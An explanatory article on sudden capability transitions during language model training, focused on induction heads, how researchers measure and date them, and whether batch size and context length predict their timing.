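# Phase transitions during language model training, and whether batch size and context length predict when capabilities emerge

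## What are phase transitions in training, and what do batch size and context length mean?

A phase transition in training is an abrupt change in a neural network's behaviour or internal structure. An ability that has barely improved for a long time develops over comparatively few training steps, often while the network's average error keeps falling smoothly. The best-studied case in language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is the formation of induction heads, small mechanisms that continue patterns from earlier in the same text. When induction heads appear depends partly on the batch size and the context length, two numbers that engineers choose before training starts.

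### Tokens, updates and the two settings

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. A token is the unit of text that the model processes, either a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose design researchers still use in small-scale experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The loss measures how far off the prediction was. For a single position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and 10.8 if the model guessed uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary.

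A language model learns in discrete updates. For each update, the model processes a batch of text sequences while its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed. The training software averages the loss over the tokens in the batch, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that average, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Because the weights change only once per batch, the number of updates and the amount of text are separate quantities.

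The batch size, B, is the number of sequences in one batch. The context length, C, is the number of tokens in each sequence (some papers say "context size"). A larger batch gives a steadier estimate of the best direction for the weights, because the peculiarities of single texts average out. Like a larger batch, a longer context puts more tokens into each update, but it also makes more earlier text available for predictions. The last token of a 1,024-token sequence has 1,023 tokens before it, compared with 63 in a 64-token sequence, and nothing carries over from one sequence to the next.

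Write U for the number of updates and N for the total number of tokens the model has read. Then

N = U × B × C.

A run of 1,000 updates, each on 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, processes 1,000 × 16 × 1,024 = 16,384,000 tokens. The same calculation works for any run in which the batch size B and context length C stay constant. A batch size quoted in tokens is B × C, which is 16,384 in this example.

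Training progress can be measured in updates or in tokens, so saying that an ability appears "early" means little without a unit. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on one billion tokens each, with batch sizes from 4 to 512 at a context length of 1,024. The run with the smallest batches made about 244,000 updates, and the run with the largest made about 1,900. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an ability appears at update 2,000 with batches of 16 and at update 1,500 with batches of 32, both at a context length of 1,024. With the larger batch, the ability appears 500 updates sooner but after more tokens, 49.2 million instead of 32.8 million.

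### How an induction head works

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. At the start, that vector encodes only the token and its place in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, the attention heads in a layer mainly move and combine information across positions, while the layer's other main component works on each position separately.

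An attention head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position t with the key at every position s up to and including t, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

weight(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √d),

where the sum runs over all positions r up to t, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. A close match between query and key gives a large weight. The head then averages the values using these weights and adds the result, after one more transformation, to the vector at position t. Loosely, the query describes what would be useful at position t, the key works as a label on position s, and the value is the content that gets across if the label fits. Nobody assigns a head its job. Whatever its queries, keys and values come to encode is a product of training.

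In the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for any token, the next token should be B if the text is repeating itself. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic study on which most later work builds, describes a pair of attention heads in different layers that together produce this prediction.

First, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one immediately before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's vector. The vector at position 2 now encodes both B and the fact that A came before it.

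| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Fits the query "A" at position 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 4, where A has just recurred, its query encodes A, and its keys carry the marks. Only the mark at position 2 matches, so the head attends mostly to that position. The value there encodes B, which the head copies to position 4, raising the score of B as the next token. Because the mark sits on B and not on the earlier A, the head attends directly to the token it has to copy.

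Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behaviour, not by the mechanism that produces it. They test for it by giving the model a random string of tokens repeated several times. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). The string is random so that the model cannot predict the next token from associations it learned in training, such as "Potter" often following "Harry". Heads meet these criteria to varying degrees, so which ones count as induction heads is a matter of judgement, though some score far above chance.

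The mechanism normally needs two layers. A head computes the attention weight between two positions from the vectors at those positions. Before any head has acted, position 2 encodes B and position 4 encodes A. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that these vectors share no information, so the query at position 4 has nothing to match at position 2. Another head must first copy the A from position 1 into position 2. That head must be in an earlier layer, because all heads in one layer read the same input.

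Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture. Their ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads. They then made the key at each position an adjustable mixture of its own key and the previous position's key, which builds the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text in a way the ordinary ones had not. Aoyama and colleagues note that a single layer can in theory perform the task if the width of the model's vectors grows exponentially, but this is impractical.

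### Why it matters for learning from a prompt

The rule "A was followed by B, so expect B after A" works whatever A and B are, even if they are surnames or product codes that never appeared in the training data. This makes it a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up an association from the prompt without any update to its weights. A person who types three examples of a task into a chatbot and then asks for a fourth is relying on in-context learning. In-weights learning, by contrast, stores associations in the model through weight updates.

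Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter novel just before and just after induction heads formed. Afterwards the model was much better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times in the passage. It was worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicted it again. Both the improvement and the error are what a copying rule would produce.

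It is less certain how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small attention-only models and concluded that induction heads account for almost all in-context learning there. For large models they had only correlational evidence. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed learning tasks from a few examples mainly to another type of head, the function vector head, and Barez and colleagues report that some induction heads turn into function vector heads as training continues. So induction heads are probably only one part of in-context learning, though an early and well-understood one.

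### Three different things called emergence

Researchers use "emergence" for at least three observations, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by the variable on the graph's horizontal axis.

If the axis is training time, the graph shows one model over one run, and emergence means that some measure of the model stays flat and then climbs steeply. An example is the formation of induction heads, for which Aoyama and colleagues use "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably.

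If the horizontal axis is model size, each point on the graph is a separate, finished model. Emergence then means that small models fail at a task and larger ones succeed, with a jump in performance somewhere between. The graph doesn't show when during training any model acquired the ability.

Grokking also concerns training time, but it involves two curves instead of one. A model reaches near-perfect scores on its training examples early on, performs badly on unseen examples for a long time, and then improves on them sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, illustrates the puzzle with addition modulo 5, in which sums wrap round to 0 on reaching 5. If the training set contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2, a lookup table gets all three right but can't answer 2 + 4, while a model that has learned the rule can also work out that 2 +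 4 = 1. Training loss doesn't distinguish between these two solutions because both fit the training examples. In grokking, the model memorizes the examples long before it learns the rule.

Pretraining differs from grokking experiments, which typically pass over a small, closed set of examples repeatedly. Aoyama and colleagues, for example, ran each of their models through its billion tokens exactly once. A model that sees each text once has little opportunity to memorise the whole set and then generalise much later. Grokking has been very useful for studying how a mechanism can develop before it affects a score. But according to Barez and colleagues, no study has yet shown that its quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining, so we can't use a delay measured on modular addition to predict when an induction head will form.

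### A loose loan from physics

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a phase transition in physics as an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with many interacting parts. Freezing water is a familiar example. Unlike everyday usage, Zhao also requires the change to become truly sharp in some limit, such as an ever larger system, so a steep curve alone is not enough. Training runs usually have no such limit, so Zhao asks only for a measurable quantity that is low before the change and high after it, and that preferably reflects the mechanism and not just the final score.

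Machine learning researchers have nonetheless borrowed the term loosely. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how terms developed for physical systems in equilibrium came to be applied to neural networks, with training time, learning rate or model size replacing temperature. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, treat the comparison as a fruitful analogy. For one much-discussed case, the point at which a network starts to reorganise its internal features, they say that whether there is a sharp transition depends on the model under study. Barez and colleagues apply the term to any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous or that behaviour and structure change together. In language model research, "phase transition" usually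 means only "abrupt change".

The choice of measure can make gradual progress look abrupt. Zhao gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question. Its accuracy may still be zero if a wrong answer remains slightly more probable each time. A small further increase then raises accuracy sharply, though nothing sudden has happened inside the model.

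### The question of dates

Engineers can forecast a planned model's average loss fairly well from its size, data and computing budget, but individual abilities are harder to forecast. The loss is averaged over so many different predictions that a sudden gain in one of them may barely change it, and tests on a half-trained model provide little information about abilities it hasn't yet gained. Barez and colleagues consider this a safety problem because such an ability could be dangerous.

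The identity N = U × B × C holds throughout a run, so it cannot by itself predict when a sudden change will begin. A forecast also needs a relation that gives the value of U at which the change begins, which the identity can then convert into tokens. Aoyama and colleagues propose such a relation for induction heads, an equation fitted to observed runs with batch size and context length as its only inputs. Both inputs are known before training starts, so the equation could predict the timing in advance if it holds for new runs.

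## What sudden changes have been observed, and how are they dated?

To predict when induction heads will form, researchers first have to find and date the transition in past training runs. They have used several measures and rules to do this, and their choices affect both how sudden a change looks and when it seems to begin.

### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. Improvements that help both positions equally cancel out, which leaves the benefit of the extra context.

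Early in training, loss was less than 0.15 nats lower on the later token than on the earlier one (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap widened to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Before the change, a model typically gave the correct later token at most 1.16 times the probability it gave the correct earlier one. Afterward, the ratio was about 1.49.

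Prefix matching, the attention pattern that defines induction heads, appeared in the same window. The average loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a visible bump there, where loss fell faster than just before or just after. A bump large enough to show in the average suggests a widespread change in the model. One-layer models had no bump. For the large models, the window covered perhaps 1–2% of training. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with it, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same transition.

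The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Better evidence comes from the altered architecture, which has the previous-token head's contribution built in. With this change, in-context learning improved earlier in models with two or more layers. For the large models, though, Olsson and colleagues had measurements from only about 15 points in training, and they acknowledge that this makes the coincidence in timing weaker evidence. They also suggest that something else, such as the model learning to combine its layers, could produce induction heads and other in-context mechanisms at the same time.

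### Three measures of copying

Later studies measure the copying mechanism more directly, using the test with a repeated random string. If the string has n tokens and appears twice, a token at position i in the second half has its earlier occurrence at position i − n, and the token to copy is at i − n + 1. The prefix-matching score of a head is the average attention weight on that position:

PS = (1/n) Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n,

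where α(i, j) is the weight that the head gives to position j when it is working at position i. Aoyama and colleagues use n = 50, or half the context length if that is smaller, and report the best head in the model. A score of 1 would mean that the head always put all its attention on the right token.

In very short contexts, a head can score well by luck. A model with a context length of 4 has at most four positions to attend to, so uniform attention gives a score of 0.25. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and concluded that a score must reach 0.72 at that context length to be better than chance at the 1% level, but only 0.16 at a context length of 16.

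A head can attend to the right token without doing anything useful with it, so logit attribution measures the head's output. The method compares how much the head directly raises the score (the "logit") of the token to copy with how much it raises the scores of the other tokens in the test sequence. It leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

Associative recall measures whether the model as a whole predicts B after A B … A. Accuracy is the share of cases in which B is the model's top prediction. Mean rank is B's average position when all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary are sorted from most to least probable, so lower is better. Aoyama and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 128. All these measures changed abruptly at about the same time during training, though accuracy rose slightly later than the others.

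### Syntactic attention in BERT

Other structures besides induction heads also form quickly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a masked language model that fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. They trained 12-layer models from three seeds, with a batch size of 256 and a context length of 512.

During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between an adjective and its noun, which Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention structure. For each type of relation, they picked the head whose strongest attention links best matched the grammar of a set of newspaper articles, then calculated the share of links these heads got right. They tested grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs. One pair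 contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

The loss dropped steeply in every run between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 updates. The syntactic attention score rose sharply at the start of the drop and then levelled off. Grammatical accuracy began to rise sharply later in the drop, so the internal structure appeared before the behaviour.

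To find out whether the structure mattered, Chen and colleagues changed what the models were trained to minimise:

training objective = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 updates, or about 13 billion tokens (the paper's "13M" appears to be an error).

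| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 updates only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither transition clearly occurred and grammatical accuracy was lower. This is much stronger evidence than timing alone, although the penalty may also have suppressed something closely tied to syntactic attention. But rewarding syntactic attention helped only early on and left the model with a much higher loss. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between syntactic attention and test loss across 25 BERT models that differed only in their seeds.

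The small gain from a brief penalty faded in longer runs, but the timing of the penalty mattered a great deal. Under the penalty, the loss had an earlier sharp drop at around 6,000 updates, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. Lifting the penalty in the middle of that drop produced the worst models.

### From small models to Pythia

A model's loss on a word, also called surprisal, helps predict how long people take to read that word. The fit to human reading times improves early in training and then often gets worse, even while the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Earlier research placed the turning point at about 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the turning point depended on specialised heads forming, not on a particular amount of text.

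Aoyama and Wilcox compared small GPT-2 models with Pythia, a family of openly released models with many public checkpoints. The specialised heads, both syntactic and induction, formed at around 64 million tokens in the GPT-2 models they examined in detail and at around 2 billion in Pythia. The 2-billion figure therefore seems specific to Pythia's training. In three of the four collections of reading data, the fit to human readers peaked at about the same point as the transition, whenever the transition occurred. They also noticed that changing the batch size moved the transition, but left the explanation to later work.

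The evidence that the heads cause the decline is weaker. When heads were disabled one at a time, no correlation between a head's specialisation and its effect on the fit remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Penalising syntactic attention during training tended to improve the final fit, while penalising copying had mixed results.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured the Pythia transition in five public training runs of models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens to 0.93 at the next public checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens. Over the same interval, the models' advantage on repeated random sequences rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats. All five runs made the jump between these two checkpoints.

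Part of the mechanism was in place before the jump. At 1.07 billion tokens, the score for previous-token heads was already 0.37, about ten times its baseline. Howe uses this early rise for forecasting. The change was not always permanent. In the 70-million-parameter model, the induction score had fallen back to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

### Changes that the loss curve hides

Most changes in a model cause no bump in the average loss. One way to find them is to compare the model's predictions with those of much simpler methods. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) did this in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* for 1,418 model instances with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most of these were checkpoints from the same few dozen runs. Besides transformers, they included Mamba and RWKV models, which process text without standard attention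 heads.

The simple methods were mostly n-gram models, which estimate a word's probability from how often it follows the preceding n − 1 words in the training data. With n = 1, the estimate is the word's overall frequency. Early in training, the language models' predictions correlated most closely with word frequency. The correlation with two-word statistics peaked next, then three-word, and so on up to five-word, while the correlations with shorter sequences declined. Word frequency, five-word statistics and a measure of similarity in meaning between a word and its context together accounted for up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities.

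The stages came in the same order in every model family. Michaelov and colleagues also trained their own models, using six seeds for each of three architectures. From update 80 onwards, these models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or above, even between architectures. This is good evidence that training has a regular sequence of stages, but not that the changes are sudden, because the peaks are broad and each stage gradually gives way to the next. The n-gram stages also reflect in-weights learning, unlike induction.

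Changes can also go unnoticed because they offset one another. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti et al., 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding them. Each update moves the weights in many directions at once. POLCA splits the resulting change in each example's loss into contributions from separate directions, then groups the examples whose contributions change similarly over training.

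In one such group, the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The group's loss along one direction fell suddenly, while its ordinary loss declined smoothly. The method also separated noun phrases that rename a preceding noun from similar-looking phrases that don't, such as items in a list. Along the same direction, the loss on one group fell as the loss on the other rose. When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, they found sudden changes only very early in training.

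These results suggest that smooth loss curves can hide abrupt learning, but a drop in loss along one direction is not the same as a new ability. If the total loss on a set of tokens declines smoothly, the model's predictions of those tokens have on average improved smoothly, even though one component of the improvement was sudden.

### Is the suddenness real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined emergence by comparing models of different sizes. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo responded in 2023 with the best-known objection to sudden emergence, that many of the reported jumps come from the scoring method. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* reproduces one of their examples, the addition of two four-digit numbers. The share of completely correct answers jumps, while edit distance, which counts the changes needed to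 correct the model's answer, improves much more gradually.

Steady progress on single digits looks like a long stall followed by a rapid rise if only fully correct answers count. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.002 to 0.03, 0.17 and 0.59.

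This explains some reported cases of emergence, but Windows on Theory argues that the jumps still matter. Many real tasks, especially those that require a chain of reasoning, succeed only if every step is right. For a user, a program with a single fatal error is very different from one that works. We also may not know in advance how to divide such tasks into parts that improve smoothly.

The scoring argument also does not explain the transitions seen within training runs. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in nats, and the prefix-matching score is an average of attention weights. Neither measure has a pass mark. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with continuous measures, and the transitions remained. Barez and colleagues list further transitions in continuous metrics and in the losses on individual examples, though they regard it as an open question which changes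 in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all.

An all-or-nothing metric can also hide a jump. When Aoyama and colleagues trained a model with a batch size of 512, its accuracy on associative recall suggested that it had failed to learn the task. But the mean rank of the correct token improved abruptly, which doesn't change accuracy unless the token reaches first place.

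The objection can also apply to continuous measures, because they can respond unevenly to steady change. Attention weights, for example, come from an exponential formula. Suppose a head chooses among 100 positions, and 99 of them match its query equally well. As the remaining position's advantage over them grows through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, its attention weight goes from 0.01 to 0.07, 0.36, 0.80 and 0.97. The prefix-matching score could therefore jump even if the network's weights were changing at a steady pace.

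Even so, attention weights, unlike exam marks, affect what the model computes. When the weight on a position goes from 0.07 to 0.80, the head passes on more than ten times as much of the content from that position. This is a real jump in the mechanism's output, however quickly or slowly the underlying changes happen.

How sudden a change looks also depends on the horizontal axis. Olsson and colleagues' window is a small part of a long training run, but the amount of text the model has read doubles during it. On a logarithmic axis, the window is therefore as wide as the stretch from 1 to 2 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues tried replacing the number of updates with the overall size of the network's weights and still found the transitions.

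### Rules for choosing a date

A transition that lasts for hundreds of updates has no single obvious date. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a researcher records a prefix-matching score every 1,000 updates. It is 0.02 up to update 3,000, then 0.10 at 4,000, 0.50 at 5,000, and 0.80 from 6,000 onwards. Different rules give different dates for this one curve:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| First knot of a three-piece line | 3,800 |
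| Sharpest upward bend | 4,000 |
| Steepest slope | between 4,000 and 5,000 |
| First checkpoint above 0.4 | 5,000 |
| First checkpoint above 0.6 | 6,000 |

Chen and colleagues used the sharpest bend. For a score f and a chosen interval Δ, they took the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

The first bracket is the gain just after t, and the second is the gain just before it. The rule finds where the slope increases most. Aoyama and colleagues describe this point as the sharpest slope, but the sharpest slope normally comes a little later. The result depends on Δ, and a small Δ makes the rule sensitive to noise in the curve.

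To reduce that sensitivity, Aoyama and Wilcox dated the change to the first checkpoint at which the score exceeds a fixed threshold. This rule is easy to apply, but the date depends on the threshold chosen. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 shifts the date by 1,000 updates. Howe first set the threshold at 50% of each run's own maximum, but switched to absolute thresholds after an outlier late in one Pythia run made that rule fail.

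For their equation, Aoyama and colleagues fitted three connected straight lines to each curve, for the initial plateau, the rise and the final plateau. The emergence point is the first "knot", where the first two lines meet. In the invented example, the first line is flat at 0.02, and the second climbs by 0.40 per 1,000 updates and passes through 0.10 at update 4,000, so they meet at update 3,800. This method needs no threshold, uses the whole curve, and dates the start of the rise instead of its middle. But it assumes that the curve has three roughly straight parts.

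A comparison between runs should use the same rule and measure to date the change in each run, since none of these dates is the correct one. If the methods differ, a gap of 1,000 updates between two studies may reflect only that difference.

### How checkpoint spacing limits precision

Saved checkpoints show only that a threshold was crossed between the last checkpoint below it and the first one above it. Fitting a line can produce a date between the two, as in the invented example, but it can't recover what happened in that interval.

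Pythia's score jumps sharply between the checkpoints at 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. Each update covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so these checkpoints correspond to updates 512 and 1,000. The two public measurements would be the same whether the score rose over 50 updates or over nearly all 488. The five runs agree only to within this interval, so their transitions could be hundreds of updates apart.

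Aoyama and Wilcox saved their early checkpoints at successive doublings, including 32, 64 and 128 million tokens. A change that their threshold rule dates to 64 million tokens therefore happened after 32 million and no later than 64 million. The later study by Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 more closely spaced checkpoints per run. They were 1 million tokens apart from 1 to 10 million, 10 million apart up to 100 million, and 100 million apart up to 1 billion.

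The number of updates between checkpoints saved at two given token counts depends on the batch size. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the average emergence point over three seeds was about 813 updates, or 426 million tokens. The checkpoints on either side, at 400 and 500 million tokens, correspond to updates 763 and 954. They are 191 updates apart, which is nearly a quarter of the estimated 813.

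Many public models have no usable checkpoints from so early in training. Aoyama and colleagues left out OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because they thought its first checkpoint, at about 4 billion tokens, probably came after the transition. Howe's measurements cast doubt on this. At 8 billion tokens, the first-generation OLMo model had an advantage of only 0.71 nats on repeated sequences, below Howe's threshold of 2 nats. It had crossed that threshold by the time it reached 12 billion tokens. For the second generation, the public checkpoints show only that the crossing happened between 1 and 21 billion tokens.

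## Why does a capability appear suddenly after a long stall?

An induction head improves predictions only when several parts of the network work together. A previous-token head must record at each position which token came before it, and a later head must use those records to find the right token and copy it to the output. If any of these parts is missing, the others don't improve the prediction. Training strengthens a part only to the extent that doing so would immediately lower the loss, so it barely strengthens any part while the others are weak.

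The parts therefore grow very slowly at first. But each gain in one part makes the others more useful, so they grow faster, and this feedback eventually produces a rapid change.

### A toy model of the stall

As an illustration, let the numbers a, b and c stand for the strengths of three parts, and suppose the ability is only as strong as their product. Its full strength is 1, and the loss is

loss = ½(1 − abc)².

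No language model has a loss this simple. Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes each number at a rate given by the slope of the loss. For a, the rate is

da/dt = (1 − abc) × bc,

where t is training time in arbitrary units. If all three numbers are 0.01, a grows at a rate of about 0.0001. If b and c were already 1, it would grow almost 10,000 times as fast.

Suppose the three numbers start at the same small value, x₀. They then stay equal, and one equation for their shared value x is enough. While x is small, 1 − x³ is close to 1, so

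dx/dt ≈ x², which gives x(t) = 1/(1/x₀ − t).

This means 1/x falls by one per unit of time. If x starts at 0.01, 1/x takes 100 units of time to fall from 100 to zero, and x rises sharply as 1/x approaches zero.

| Time | x | Strength of the ability, abc | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 98.1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
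| 99.5 | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

By t = 90, each part is ten times as strong as it was at the start, but the loss has fallen by only 0.2%. Nearly all of the drop in loss comes in the last few units of time.

The last two rows use the full equation because the approximation breaks down once x is large. The approximation would make x infinite at t = 100, whereas in the full equation growth slows as abc approaches 1. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes the same contrast in networks with more than two layers. The simplified equations for early training also reach infinity in a finite time, while real training typically slows near the next flat region or minimum.

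The length of the stall depends heavily on the number of parts. With two factors, the same steps give dx/dt ≈ x, so x grows exponentially and approaches 1 after about ln(1/x₀). Starting from 0.01, this takes 4.6 units of time, compared with 100 for three factors. Starting from 0.001 lengthens the wait to 6.9 units with two factors and 1,000 with three. With a single factor there is no stall, because progress is fastest at the beginning. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) credits Jacot and colleagues with the corresponding result for deep linear networks: as the starting values shrink, the wait grows logarithmically at depth two and as a power law at greater depths.

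This happens because of the shape of the loss near zero. The point a = b = c = 0 is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving all three numbers from zero to a small value ε lowers the loss by about ε³, compared with ε² when there are two numbers. For ε = 0.01, the loss falls by about one millionth instead of one ten-thousandth.

Small differences at the start can also change when the takeoff happens. Raising x₀ from 0.01 to 0.011 moves it from about 100 to about 91. Real training is messier, since the model's parts start at unequal strengths and the batches are random. Most language models are also trained with optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge small updates. The formula therefore explains why there is a stall but can't predict how many updates it will last.

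### Supplying the missing parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a three-factor model of this kind to plan an experiment on real transformers. If a stall happens because several parts develop together, then supplying all but one of them ready-made should let the last one develop smoothly from the start.

The networks had two attention layers with eight heads each, and no other layers. Each training example contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. Because the labels changed at random between examples, the network couldn't memorize them and had to find the character's earlier appearance and copy the label after it. Accuracy stalled at about 50% while the network guessed between the two labels in the example, then rose abruptly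 to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with some of the network's activations (its intermediate results) "clamped" to the correct values throughout, while the rest of the network trained.

| Supplied ready-made | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then an abrupt drop |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
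| The whole first-layer part | Matching and copying | Abrupt drop, lasting less than half as long |
| Copying | The first-layer part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about a quarter as long |
| The first-layer part and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| The first-layer part and matching | Copying | Smooth decline with no plateau |

One study concluded that the sudden change comes mainly from the interaction of three parts: the previous-token step in the first layer, the induction head's matching, and its copying. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy.

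Training one part alone gives stronger evidence than watching it grow in an ordinary run, where each part's growth depends on the others and so every part can seem to appear suddenly. Singh and colleagues found that copying changed abruptly during normal training but improved smoothly when they trained it alone.

The effect was also graded. Singh and colleagues supplied one induction head with partly correct attention and varied how correct it was. As the head's preference for the right label weakened towards none, the smooth decline first slowed and then turned back into a plateau and a drop.

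A ready-made part helps only if the other parts can use its output. Singh and colleagues froze the first layer of a new network at weights from a fully trained one. The new network learned much faster when the two had started from the same seed than when they had started from different seeds. Both versions of the layer did the same job, but they stored the results in different directions of the vectors. This is why the researchers clamp activations rather than weights in their main experiments.

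Knowing the parts also helps explain why the timing shifts. When the model had more kinds of character to tell apart, the whole transition came later, and clamping showed that the delay came from matching, with copying unaffected. Adding more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, though they did not test this.

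Extra heads sped up learning even though the task didn't require them. A network that could use only one of its eight second-layer heads still solved the task, but later than the full network, and the delay depended on which head it used. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form in the full network. This fits the toy model, in which a slightly better start saves a lot of time.

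All this evidence comes from very small networks on one artificial task, although the division into three parts held across five seeds. Clamping isolated matching and copying, but never the first-layer part.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied that missing part alone and found that it can still appear abruptly. They trained a single attention layer to output, at each position, the token just before it. Networks trained on fewer than about 300 sequences spread their attention evenly over all positions. Above that number, they attended to the previous token, and the loss dropped sharply. In their theory, these are two competing solutions, and the amount of data determines which is better.

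Their result depends on softmax, the exponential formula that normally turns scores into attention weights. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the previous-token pattern sharpened gradually as the amount of training data grew. They conclude that softmax gives no advance signal of the change. But they trained a separate network for each amount of data, and a single network can still make progress during training before its loss falls.

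### Learning where to look

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports such hidden progress. In its main task, the model is given 16 random numbers and must repeat the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, with sums wrapping round to 0 at 17. For each sum, it must attend to two particular positions. The model had one layer and one attention head, and it received new examples at every update, so memorising a fixed training set could not explain the delay.

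Between updates 50 and 150, the loss barely moved, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably. The model had already learned to repeat the first number, which is the easy part of the task. For the rest, it tended to output the same number over and over, and its internal vectors at different positions were nearly parallel.

To test whether attention was slowing the model's learning, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made it much longer. When they fixed the parts that produce the attention pattern at their final values and retrained the rest from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Giving the model its final embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) or its final feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, did not remove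 the plateau.

So most of the delay in this task comes from learning where to attend, and the model quickly learns how to use the information. This is consistent with the idea of interacting parts, because a single attention head contains several. Its queries affect the output only through their products with the keys, and the resulting weights then multiply the values.

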